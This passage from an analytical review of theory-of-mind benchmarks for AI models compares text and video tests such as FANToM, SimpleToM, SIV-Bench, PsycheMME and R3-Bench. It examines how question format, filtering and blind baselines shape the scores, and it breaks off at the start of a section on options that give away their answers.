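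PercepToM's success doesn't show that the models can infer a belief, because the program takes the step from access to belief for them when it deletes text. The model then has only the information Lucas has, so the question tests reading comprehension and no longer meets Quesque and Rossetti's non-merging condition.

Deletion did not fix everything. On true-belief items in Percept-ToMi, GPT-4o scored only 0.660 even with the correct list. It scored 1.000 with SymbolicToM, an earlier method that also restricts the text to what the character knows. Jung and colleagues suspect that SymbolicToM did better because it rewords the question, changing "Where will Bob look for the celery?" to "Where is the celery?". If they are right, the wording of the question made GPT-4o fail about a third of these items, even though the character's belief agreed with everything the model had read. On the false-belief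 conversations, deletion using the correct list raised GPT-4o's score from 0.006 to 0.571, but Claude 3 Sonnet reached only 0.058. A later method, *PICTURE* (2026), reveals what a character doesn't know instead of hiding it.

### Six questions about one missed remark

The strict score on these conversations is deliberate. Kim and colleagues wrote six types of question for *FANToM*, all of which depend on who knows a certain fact. In their example, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The six types are three questions in two formats each:

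- Belief: what breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- Answerability: who knows the correct answer to the question of what breed the dog is? The model lists the characters, and separately says yes or no for each.
- Information access: the same two formats, but now the prompt states that the dog is a golden retriever and asks who knows this.

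A model that keeps track of who was there should answer every question in a set correctly. If it gets only some right, Kim and colleagues call its theory of mind "illusory". Their headline score therefore counts a set as correct only if every answer is correct, not counting the belief question that the model answers in its own words. A second, stricter score includes that question.

In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, got 12.3% of the sets right, while people got 87.5%. A prompt to think step by step raised GPT-4's score to 26.6% for the June version, but only to 14.8% for the October version. Kim and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, on some of the conversations and tested it on others. It did about as well as people on individual types of question, but got only 53.7% of the sets entirely right.

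In 2023, models did much better at choosing what Kailey believes than at listing who knew about the dog, even though the belief depends on who knew. A year later, Jung and colleagues reported the opposite order of difficulty on the same conversations. The question format probably explains much of this. A guess between two beliefs is right half the time, whereas four characters allow fifteen lists, only one of which is correct. When asked a yes-or-no question about each character, the June version of GPT-4 scored 90.3 out of 100 on information access. So models can look good or bad at access on the same conversations, depending on whether they mark each utterance, answer yes or no for each character, or produce a complete list.

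In a 2026 rerun on a sample of 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets, four newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each got more than 60% of the sets entirely right, with GPT-5.5 at 67.4%. An AI model graded these answers, while the 2023 scores used string matching and text similarity, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the change of grader is unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

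People's lead over the models is less certain than the figures suggest. The 87.5% comes from graduate students in computer science who got 28 of 32 sets right, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also had fewer questions to get right. They answered the two-option belief question and the two list questions, but Kim and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions as redundant, while the models had to get those right too. People probably still do better, but 32 sets are too few to show by how much.

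When asked to list who knows something, models sometimes include characters who don't and omit characters who do. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador and Nathaniel joins only afterwards, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story. In other cases, a model left out a character who had been there to hear something because he had never explicitly confirmed knowing it. In 2023, models more often listed people who did not know than left out people who did, and step-by-step prompts shifted the balance towards leaving people out. Newer models now err on that side, perhaps because they reason at length by default. Some items are also faulty, such as one in which a character greets Nina by the name of a woman who left earlier, yet the answer key treats him as knowing that Nina is somebody else.

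*Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports an even higher figure for a method in which the model reasons recursively about characters' perspectives. With the best model, the method answered 97.53% of 324 *FANToM* questions correctly, but these were all belief questions, and the score didn't require getting a whole set right. The remaining errors include a mistake about access, which was supposed to be the easy part. In the question about Nathaniel, the model treats someone who arrived late as having heard the whole conversation.

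### The shopper and the mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked further along the chain. Each of their stories has two sentences. In one of them, a can of crisps has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the till. Three questions follow:

- Awareness: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
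- Judgment: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The first question is about a mental state, and the others are application questions. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so answering correctly requires the unstated fact that nobody can see through a closed can. Gu and colleagues used language models to write 3,600 stories based on ten kinds of situation, such as hidden flaws in second-hand goods or misconduct that nobody witnessed. They kept the 1,147 stories for which three crowdworkers all approved every element.

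The paper tests 21 models, and the version published in 2026 includes GPT-5. Each question has two possible answers, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| Model | Awareness (%) | Behaviour (%) | Judgment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
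| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The models have no trouble with what Mary knows, but unlike children, they did much worse when asked what a character would do. A benchmark that divided its questions into perception and cognition would miss this difference, because it would put questions about mental state, behaviour and judgment all under cognition. The gap has not closed steadily. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the behaviour score hardly changed, while the judgment score doubled.

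GPT-3.5 got only 7.6% of the behaviour questions right. Guessing would get about 50%, so a score this low suggests that the model consistently applies a wrong rule. The most obvious explanation is that models answer from all the information in the story, including what the character doesn't know. The story says there is mould in the can, so reporting it seems sensible and paying seems unreasonable.

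A bias towards answering no could explain part of this pattern. The character in these stories is never aware of the problem and always acts reasonably, so the correct answers never vary. A model that always gave the negative answer would score 100% on awareness and 0% on judgment, and Llama-3.1 405B comes close, with 97.8% and 10.0%. This bias cannot explain the behaviour scores, because "pay" and "report the mould" are both things Mary might do. The behaviour scores are therefore better evidence of a gap. They are about 31 to 46 percentage points lower than the awareness scores for the three models from late 2023 onwards without built-in reasoning (Llama, Claude and GPT-4o). Stories in which Mary does find out about the problem, the equivalent of true-belief items, would show how much of the 95% or more on awareness comes from this bias.

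Behaviour scores also depended on the type of situation. They were much higher in stories about healthcare products, possibly because companies train their models to be careful with medical topics. Some models made better judgments about stories with opaque containers, which resemble a classic false-belief task in which a Smarties tube holds something unexpected. Gu and colleagues suggest that familiarity helped in these cases, which would be pattern matching in the sense used here. According to *DialToM* (2026), a second benchmark, RecToM, shows a similar drop from inferring mental states to predicting behaviour.

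### What a reminder recovers

A model may fail to predict that Mary will pay because it can't connect awareness with behaviour, or because it can but doesn't do so without help. Gu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving three models help. This included a reminder, which put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt, and an instruction to think step by step.

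| Model | Behaviour: no help | Reminder | Step by step | Judgment: no help | Reminder | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 82.8 | 62.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 58.2 | 89.5 | 57.2 | 10.0 | 25.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 96.9 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 84.1 | 39.4 |

The reminder contains only what the model itself had produced, yet it brings behaviour scores to between 83% and 97%. Most of the failures on that question therefore seem to occur because the model doesn't use what it could have said if asked. However, the reminder also signals that awareness matters to the answer, and noticing this without a hint is arguably a large part of what people mean by understanding others.

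Thinking step by step helped less because the steps were often about the wrong thing. In one story Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden in it, and her neighbour sees her with the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would put safety first, and predicted a call to animal control. It never asked whether the neighbour could know. A general instruction to consider everybody's mental state made little difference: GPT-4o's behaviour score went from 49.5% to 47.3%. With both the reminder and a step-by-step prompt tailored to the task, according to Ai2's *Applying theory of mind*, GPT-4o reached 93.5% on behaviour and 94.7% on judgment. (Ai2 is the institute where several of the researchers worked.)

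Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, pursued the same question with three small open models. Llama-3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness but only 28.9% on behaviour. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and a few steps of extra training on an answered question from a similar story raised it to 69.7%. Putting such an answered question in the prompt instead raised it to 66.0% but lowered the judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to think about what characters know, both scores should have gone up. Saxena and colleagues accept that improvement with help doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge, and that continued failure despite help doesn't prove the model incapable.

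The testing procedure also affects the scores. Gu and colleagues measured the same Llama model at 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment. Saxena and colleagues took whichever answer the model rated most probable, and their figures differ from these by about 10 points on the first two questions and by 28 on the third. Small differences between models on this test therefore mean little unless the same team tested both.

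On other benchmarks the gap was smaller or ran the other way. On OpenToM, another set of stories, Saxena and colleagues found differences of −0.8 to 8.5 points between questions about characters' attitudes and questions that take several steps. On DynToM, which follows characters' mental states across a series of scenes, Qwen2.5 7B did 7.3 points better on questions about how those states change than on questions about what they are. Even with tables reminding them of the characters' mental states, Qwen answered only 42.2% of all the DynToM questions correctly, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 20B 14.5%, with seven or eight options per question. All three models are far smaller than the leading ones, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in those.

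### Newer models and harder access questions

Large models no longer have trouble with the simplest link, from what a character could see to what she believes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a test in which two painters act and a character sees only one of them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on 60 items each. Three models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) also solved it, but three with 3 billion did not. One of these smaller models, Qwen2.5 3B, got 87% right, but it was 28 points more accurate when the painter the character saw had acted last, so it was partly naming the most recent colour.

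A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested whether a model's own knowledge leaks into its answer about someone else, the error PercepToM was built to prevent. The researchers asked for probabilities instead of a single answer, which should reveal even a slight leak. GPT-5 put close to 100% on the container where the mistaken character should look and close to 0% on the one actually holding the object. GPT-4o was erratic, giving the correct answer only 43% in one condition.

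*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of newer models. It tests 22 models, from Llama-2 to GPT-5.1, on 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English, based on 46 psychological tasks. The oldest models averaged between 45% and 55% accuracy, and the best averaged above 80%. On tasks that earlier benchmarks already covered, most items had an average accuracy of 90% or more across all the models, so those tasks now barely distinguish the leading ones.

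In these results, perception questions were harder for models than cognition questions, the opposite of what the contrast between the two would suggest. Models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language, mostly scoring between 80% and 95%, and worst on "percept" tasks, which ask what a scene looks like from where another person stands. The median score on percept tasks was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although the human annotators agreed with one another on every item. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but 62% on a task about what people know given what they could perceive, even though children master the second skill earlier.

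The scores alone don't establish Tong and colleagues' conclusion that models imitate theory of mind by matching linguistic patterns. A model could reason well about emotions and badly about space, and most people wouldn't call someone a pattern matcher for failing to picture the far side of a table. One of the spatial tasks reuses just five layouts with the object names swapped, so a model that misreads one layout will fail many items. Models also had to answer directly, without written steps, which makes it much harder to work out a view from another position. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that access questions are easy and belief questions are hard. Models seem to do much worse at saying whether Nora could see the jar from the doorway than at saying who was in the room when Daniel moved the keys, though both are access questions.

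*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) also found access to be a weak point. Models wrote out what each character believes in 895 stories from ToMBench, then labeled a list of such beliefs in seven ways. One label says whether the information is private to one character, shared by some, or public. Models got between 56% and 75% of these labels right, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both at about 67%. The answer key for these labels comes from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which matched human labels of all seven kinds 94% of the time on 21 trial stories. Choosing between "shared" and "public" is a finer judgment than saying who was present, so these low scores do not directly contradict the high ones that Jung and colleagues reported.

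In the more telling cases, a model answered every ordinary question about a story correctly, but when it listed the characters' beliefs, it included a character knowing about an event that took place in that character's absence. Models also ranked differently on the two tasks: Gemma-3 27B came second at writing out beliefs and ninth at answering the questions. A model that relied on one settled record of who believes what should not perform so differently on them. However, a model may also write a poor list for other reasons, such as leaving out beliefs that seem too obvious to mention.

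In most of these stories, a character either perceived something or did not. *MuSeToM* (2026) covers less clear-cut cases. It uses written descriptions of cues to different senses and tests whether models can judge if a cue gives a character enough reason to change her mind. Models were much better at detecting that a belief might change than at saying what the new belief would be. They also tended to change the character's belief too readily, treating striking but weak or indirect cues as conclusive. For example, hearing something clink in the kitchen gives Nora some evidence about her keys, but not enough for a model to conclude that she now knows about the jar.

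## Video and film: scores on visible cues and on mental states

A written story usually states who was in the room, but a model given a film clip has to work this out from pictures and sound. It may therefore misjudge what somebody wants because it missed a glance, not because it reasoned badly. Video benchmark designers often try to separate these two kinds of error by sorting questions into categories and comparing the scores. Models usually score highest on questions about what is visible. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the other questions being about mental states, because the categories also differ in answer format, in which questions were filtered out, and in how well people agree on the answers.

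### Three categories and a thirty-point gap

*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube, averaging about half a minute, and 5,455 multiple-choice questions about them. Scene questions cover actions, facial expressions, people's appearance and their surroundings. State questions cover intentions, emotions, attitudes and relationships. Prediction questions are about what will happen next, or what would happen if something were different. These three categories correspond roughly to perception, mental-state and application questions. The examples below are questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash got wrong.

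| Category | Clip and question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A girl sits on a kitchen counter and argues with her father. What is she wearing? | Pyjamas (the model chose a dress) |
| State | An employee fakes an eye infection, gets leave and slips out with a sly smile. What does he feel? | Happiness (the model chose fear) |
| Prediction | A client haggles a contractor down from $5,000 to $3,000. Will he be happy with the quality of the work? | Yes, because they reached an agreement |

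The third answer is debatable, since agreeing on a price doesn't guarantee good work.

Scores on the original clips, in per cent, were as follows:

| Model | Scenes | States | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.07 | 54.30 | 60.45 |
| GPT-4o | 79.10 | 52.73 | 59.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 75.73 | 52.25 | 59.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 51.22 | 40.24 | 42.69 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 39.20 | 41.95 | 43.79 |

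Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on the full set, scored 31 points higher on scenes than on states. With thousands of questions, that gap is too large to be chance. But the gap is much smaller in the weaker models, and LLaVA-OneVision did slightly worse on scenes, which doesn't show that it understands mental states better than visible cues. The large Qwen model scored about 25 points higher than the small one on scenes and 12 points higher on states. The gap therefore reflects the stronger models' improvement at seeing as well as their trouble with states.

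Prompting the models to think step by step hardly helped. None of the seven larger models' overall scores changed by more than about a third of a point, although some of these models already reason at length by default.

### What the categories contain

The state score is harder to interpret because it includes relationship questions, such as whether two people are coach and player or teammates. The answers are facts about people's roles, often clear from a uniform or a whistle, and not mental states in the sense used here. Of the benchmark's ten question types, models scored lowest on this one, which pulls the state average down.

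Relationship questions also seem to have more options. Kong and colleagues say every question has five, but their sample relationship question lists all 14 relationships in the benchmark, from grandparent and child to buyer and seller. A random guess is right 20% of the time with five options and about 7% of the time with 14. The standard correction (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *s* is the score and *c* is the chance level, sets guessing to 0% and a perfect score to 100%. For the state category, *c* depends on the share of relationship questions, so the table gives three cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

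| Category | Score (%) | Chance level (%) | Corrected score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 85.07 | 20.0 | 81.3 |
| States, if no question has 14 options | 54.30 | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| States, if half have 14 options | 54.30 | 13.6 | 47.1 |
| States, if all have 14 options | 54.30 | 7.1 | 50.8 |
| Predictions | 60.45 | 20.0 | 50.6 |

The gap between scenes and states is at least 30 points in every case, so the extra answer options don't explain it. They could explain much of the smaller gap between states and predictions, which shrinks from 6 points to about 3.5 if half the state questions have 14 options.

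The difficulty of the relationship questions may matter more. Suppose, for illustration, that they made up half the state category and Gemini got 40% of them right. Its 54.3% average would then mean it scored 68.6% on intentions, emotions and attitudes. That would still be well below 85%, but it would roughly halve the gap.

Many of the mistakes on relationships are also close to the expected answer. Models often labeled a boss and an employee as colleagues, or a coach and a player as teammates. In one clip, two people in school uniforms spell out "LOVE" with their hands. The expected answer is that they are a couple, but a model that calls them classmates is presumably also right. Kong and colleagues classify this mistake as ignoring key visual details, which is a different failure from misreading someone's intentions.

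The scene category has the opposite problem, because some of its questions require inference. One asks which clues in the surroundings suggest people's economic status, and the options include a large house with luxury goods. Another asks about the weather on an evening walk, which the viewer has to infer from thick scarves and down jackets. The questions about facial expressions have options such as "a tense, embarrassed expression", and embarrassment is a mental state. Psychologists have long argued about this overlap between decoding a face and reasoning from a situation. A GPT model assigned each question to its category based on the wording of the question and options, without the clip.

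### Which questions survived the filters

The scores also depend on how Kong and colleagues selected the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash watched the clips and wrote about ten questions with answers for each, about 27,000 in total, and GPT-4o mini added four wrong options to each question. The researchers then discarded every question that these two models and Gemini 2.0 Pro all answered correctly. At least two human annotators independently answered each remaining question, and the researchers kept it only if the annotators agreed on the answer. This left 3,096 questions. The annotators wrote another 2,359, with instructions to make them demanding.

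The filter keeps a benchmark from being too easy, but the 31-point gap on the harder questions it leaves can't be used to estimate the gap on ordinary questions about ordinary clips. Suppose the filter removed half the questions in each category, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have answered all of those correctly. On the unfiltered set, it would have scored about 92.5% on scenes and 77% on states, a gap of about 15.5 points. If the filter removed many more scene questions than state questions, the original gap could have been larger or smaller, depending on the proportions.

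Kong and colleagues take disagreement among the three models as a sign that a question needs deeper social reasoning. But some of the remaining questions, such as one about a man who slightly raises an eyebrow, only require noticing a small visual detail.

The researchers also compared models with people on the 200 human-written questions that models got wrong most often. Three crowdworkers who had not worked on the benchmark averaged 74.4%. Of the newer models, Gemini 3 Pro got 45.5% and GPT-5.1 got 39%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 37%. Choosing questions that models often get wrong exaggerates people's lead. People also disagreed with the answer key on about a quarter of the questions. The human scores aren't reported separately for scenes and states, so we can't tell whether people find the state questions harder too.

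### Whether people show the same drop

If a question about someone's feelings has two defensible answers, even a person who understands those feelings perfectly will sometimes pick the one not in the answer key. So a drop in scores from questions about visible cues to questions about mental states is evidence about models only to the extent that it is larger than the drop people show.

*PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports human scores by category. The benchmark has 1,000 questions about 630 video episodes, taken from public datasets, vlogs and interviews, and covers eight abilities. In an example from the paper, somebody frowns over a task and says, "Let me finish explaining before you help." A *grounding* question would ask who is speaking to whom, an *understanding* question what state the person is in, and a *need* question what support the person wants and would accept.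 A *timing* question would ask whether to step in now or keep listening. The other four abilities are deciding what to say, deciding what to do, using what is known from earlier meetings, and respecting safety and consent.

Three AI agents helped build the questions. One proposed a question and an answer, a second answered the question without seeing the first agent's answer, and a third compared the two answers. Five researchers with backgrounds in psychology then had to approve each question unanimously.

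In the main results table, Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of 17 models, scores 91.76 on grounding, 79.68 on understanding and 69.97 on needs. These scores also reflect the quality of the model's explanations, so part of the drop may come from weaker explanations. The appendix has scores for the answers alone, as well as the scores of five annotators who answered a random sample of 300 questions.

| Ability | Gemini 3.6 Flash (%) | People (%) |
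|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 93.82 | 91.91 |
| Understanding | 82.19 | 82.78 |
| Needs | 76.29 | 80.65 |
| Timing | 66.67 | 79.43 |
| What to say | 82.99 | 86.98 |
| What to do | 93.62 | 85.13 |
| Memory | 96.72 | 82.50 |
| Risk and consent | 93.15 | 89.19 |
| Average | 85.68 | 84.82 |

Most of Gemini's drop also appears in people's scores. From grounding to understanding, Gemini's score falls by 11.6 points and people's by 9.1. From grounding to needs, the scores fall by 17.5 and 11.3 points. The human figures are imprecise, since the sample had only 36 questions on understanding and 31 on needs, and people and models did not answer exactly the same set. Even so, Gemini's drop on understanding is not a measure of what it can't do.

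Gemini and people had nearly the same average score, but Gemini did 14 points better at using earlier information and 13 points worse at timing. Timing was hard for all the models. On 21 of the 72 timing questions, at least five of the eight proprietary models chose the same wrong option. This suggests a shared bias, though some answers in the key may also be doubtful, since people disagreed with the key on about a fifth of the timing questions in the sample they answered.

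Question format explains much of the drop on understanding. Nearly all the grounding questions ask for one option from a list. About a fifth of the understanding questions and over a third of the need questions have a harder format, in which the model must either pick every correct option or answer in its own words. An average over the 17 models, worked out from the published scores and counts of correct answers, shows how much this matters:

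| Ability | All questions (%) | Single-choice questions only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| Understanding | 74.6 | 85.0 |
| Needs | 60.1 | 63.8 |

With the format held constant, the gap between grounding and understanding shrinks from 11 points to about 2. The gap between grounding and needs stays above 20 points, so format can't be the main reason for it. That gap is smaller among the best models, where the highest single-choice scores are 95.6% for grounding, 92.3% for understanding and 87.1% for needs.

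The open questions about needs partly test how fully a model answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash got at least partial credit on 30 of the 35, but full credit on only 10. Claude Opus 5 got at least partial credit on 31 and full credit on 24. Across all the open questions in the benchmark, Claude's answers averaged 52 words and Gemini's 16. Gemini may have understood what people needed about as well as Claude but written less of it down.

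The results show that a benchmark's scores can fall steadily from questions about visible cues to questions about mental states, even when scores on the most comparable questions barely fall. They don't show that models read people as well as people do, because smaller models got well over half the answers right without any video. The next section discusses this problem.

### Events and mental states from the same clips

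A fairer comparison would take both kinds of question from the same clips and give them the same number of options. *Read the Room* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a benchmark called R3-Bench. In one example, a man holds out his hand to shake another man's. When the other man doesn't notice, the first puts the hand on his own head, as if he had always meant to. A third man sees through this and pats him on the shoulder. Experts described such scenes as chains of events and mental states. In this one, the missed handshake leads to a belief ("he didn't see me"), the belief to embarrassment, and the embarrassment to an intention to cover up.

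GPT-4o turned each link into questions with five options, and the experts corrected or discarded the faulty ones. The resulting 4,840 questions include some about single events, some about single mental states, and some about what caused what. These are the scores when models also received subtitles:

| | Events (%) | Beliefs (%) | Intentions (%) | Desires (%) | Emotions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
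| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 76.2 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.1 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 65.8 |
| People | 93.9 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 93.6 |

People did about equally well on events and on mental states (93.9% and 93.0%), so ambiguity can't explain why the models did worse on mental states. GPT-4o's score fell by 17 points, from 89.8% to 72.4%. The four scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro combine to about 78.6%, a fall of 14 points. (The paper prints a total of 85.17% for Gemini, which doesn't fit its own breakdown.)

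Most of the drop comes from questions about emotions. Gemini scored within 8 points of its event score on beliefs, intentions and desires, but 27 points below it on emotions. Tong and colleagues found the reverse with written tests, where emotions were among the easiest topics. A story often names the feeling or describes events that make it obvious, whereas in a clip the feeling may show only in a face or a tone of voice. If this explains the gap, Gemini is failing more at decoding expressions than at reasoning about minds. Answer options that were too similar could also explain it, though people had no trouble choosing between them.

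Models did better on questions about causes than on questions about the mental states themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 88.3% of the "why" questions and 86.2% of those about effects. The wording helps because it supplies one of the two things the model has to connect. A model asked why the woman felt embarrassed, for example, doesn't have to notice that she was. SimpleToM's reminder of a model's earlier answer about a character's awareness helped in a similar way.

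The selection of clips weakens the comparison. Volunteers and crowdworkers submitted each clip with a question that had to involve a mental state. Niu and colleagues rejected any question that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly, and the experts then wrote the chains for the remaining questions. A clip was therefore included only if Gemini got a question involving a mental state wrong, and there was no such requirement for events. This probably lowers models' scores on mental states but not people's. The effect should be weaker for models unlike Gemini 1.5 Pro, though different models often make the same mistakes.

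The 316 original questions form a separate, harder test. People got 80.1% of them right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.2% and GPT-4o 48.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst where somebody's words contradicted their behaviour (48.2%, against 78.8% for people). It was close to people on questions that required imagining something beyond the clip (68.8%, against 75.0%). Gemini 1.5 Pro got between 35% and 39% right, even though the test was supposed to contain only questions it had failed. Some of its original failures must have been due to chance or to how it received the clip, which will happen whenever questions are chosen because one model got them wrong.

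### Whole chains and extra training

Niu and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every question about a chain correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 36.6% of chains, although it got 86.3% of individual questions right. For GPT-4o, the figures were 25.4% and 82.6%. Niu and colleagues conclude that models lack a structured understanding of what is going on and only appear to have one.

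As with the question sets in *FANToM*, though, a low score for whole chains doesn't by itself show incoherence, because occasional mistakes are enough to produce one. The published percentages imply about 347 chains, or roughly 14 questions per chain. If Gemini's errors were scattered at random over chains of that length, it would get only 13% of chains entirely right (0.863¹⁴ ≈ 0.13). Its actual score is nearly three times as high. By the same calculation, people's overall accuracy of 92.2% would give 32%, but they got 60.5%. Some of the excess in both cases comes from variation in chain length, since short chains are easier to get entirely right.

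Extra training gives a clearer hint that something other than social understanding affects the scores. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate questions about film clips from scripts and existing annotations, then trained Qwen2-VL 7B on 13,000 of them. Its score on the chain questions rose from 74.9% to 88.7%, above the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its score on the emotion questions rose from 58.9% to 80.1%. On the harder, human-written questions, the trained model scored only 42.1%, 17 points behind Gemini.

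GPT-4o wrote both the training questions and the chain questions by the same rules, so the small model may have learned what GPT-4o's correct answers tend to look like. It evidently learned something more general too, because it improved by about 4 to 5 points on two older video benchmarks, Social-IQ 2.0 and IntentQA. The large gain on similar questions and the smaller gains elsewhere are consistent with the model having learned both.

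### Motives that change as a story unfolds

Half-minute clips rarely give viewers a reason to reconsider why someone did something. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses sequences of images with accompanying story text. In one story, a woman called Debbie is managing a formal dinner and ends up alone at a table. When she reaches for a phone, the expected motive is curiosity. Two images later, the phone shows a photograph of several people, and the expected motive becomes a wish to feel close to her family. The benchmark has 1,000 such stories and asks about 4,023 actions, each presented with the story up to that point.

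Each action comes with four questions based on two psychological lists of motives, an eight-level version of Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Steven Reiss's sixteen basic desires. For each list, one question is answered with labels, such as "love and belonging", and the other with motives written out for the story. More than one answer can be correct. An exact match requires all the correct options and no others, while a second measure, F1, gives credit for partial overlap.

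On motives written out for the story, people matched the answer key exactly 78.6% of the time with Maslow's list and 63.9% with Reiss's. The best of eight models reached 52.9% and 30.7%. People scored much higher, but the three who set the answer key and the three who took the test were all computer science graduate students, who may share ways of reading a story that other people don't.

A model's exact-match score also depends on how many options it selects. Phi-4-multimodal, a small model, had the most exact matches overall (39.2%), but Grok 4.1 Fast had a much better F1 score (55.0%, against 42.8%). Grok tended to add motives that weren't in the answer key, about three for every one it missed. Phi-4-multimodal probably selected fewer options. Exact-match scoring treats adding a plausible second motive for Debbie as a mistake, though it isn't obviously a failure to understand her.

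No model answered every question about a story correctly more than 0.8% of the time, which is unsurprising with about 16 questions per story and fewer than 40% exact matches. Longer stories were not consistently harder. Most models did better with six to nine images than with five or fewer, and the clearest decline came only beyond 13. The images contributed little to some scores. Grok's F1 was 54.0% from the text alone and 37.0% from the images alone, so for that model the benchmark mostly tests reading.

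Chung and colleagues did not ask about visible details, so their results can't show a drop in scores from perception to mental states, but they do show a related difference among motives. Average F1 scores were between 50% and 60% for motives such as eating, safety and romance, which a single image can reveal through a plate of food or a kiss, and between 20% and 30% for status, independence and self-actualization. Chung and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the need to combine evidence from the whole story. Vague labels could have the same effect, and people also score lower with Reiss's sixteen categories than with Maslow's eight broader ones. Still, some questions about motives, which are usually classed as mental states, need little more than recognising what is in the picture.

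## Answering without seeing the scene

Suppose a test asks why Daniel moved Nora's keys and offers three answers: to stop her from driving after several glasses of wine, to polish them, or to win a bet. A model that has never read the story will probably choose the first. To find out how often this happens, researchers give the model the question and options without the story or video, and call its score the blind baseline.

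If a model scores well above chance without seeing the scene, the questions and options give away part of the answer. Sometimes this is because of careless writing, such as when the correct option tends to be the longest, and sometimes it is because the correct answer describes what people usually do. A model can reasonably rely on what people usually do, as people themselves do, but its correct answer is then weak evidence that it understood the scene. A high score without the scene also doesn't show that the model would ignore the scene if it had it. To test that, researchers need to supply the missing evidence, or the wrong evidence, and see how the answers change.

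### What survives without the video

Hu and colleagues ran both kinds of check on PsycheMME, where models score higher on who did what to whom (grounding) than on what people need. Two small models answered all 1,000 questions under four conditions:

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | MiniCPM-V4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 64.04 | 57.22 |
| Also the transcript | 67.04 | 60.05 |
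| Also the video frames | 73.44 | 65.67 |
| Also both | 76.54 | 69.65 |

Qwen kept more than four fifths of its full score without any visual or audio input, which is a lot for a test in which not every question is single-choice. Still, that input changed roughly one answer in eight from wrong to right, or more if it also changed some right answers to wrong.

The loss was uneven across abilities. When the models had the transcript but no video, grounding fell by 30.65 points for Qwen and 45.16 for MiniCPM. The overall scores weight the eight abilities equally, so the other seven fell by an average of (8 × 9.50 − 30.65) / 7 ≈ 6.5 points for Qwen and about 4.5 for MiniCPM. Questions about visible interaction therefore depend heavily on the video, while the models keep most of their score without it on questions about people's states and needs and how to respond to them. This complicates the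 usual comparison between categories, because the high grounding score is the best evidence that the models used the video, and more of the lower scores on mental states could come from guessing or reading the transcript.

A model that answers from the transcript is using evidence rather than guessing, since a remark like "let me finish" reveals what the speaker needs. Removing the transcript while leaving the video lowered Qwen's score on needs by 10.31 points. When the transcript was kept but the video was cut to a single frame from the middle, Qwen's scores fell by 12.63 points on grounding and 6.41 on understanding people's states, so a still picture supplies a good part of what the video does.

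A smaller experiment shows directly that a model can guess well and still use evidence. Hu and colleagues took 40 questions that depend on earlier meetings with the same person. Qwen answered 42.5% correctly with no record of those meetings, 82.5% with the right record, and 45.0% with somebody else's record. The improvement therefore came from the relevant facts rather than the extra text.

### Options that give themselves away

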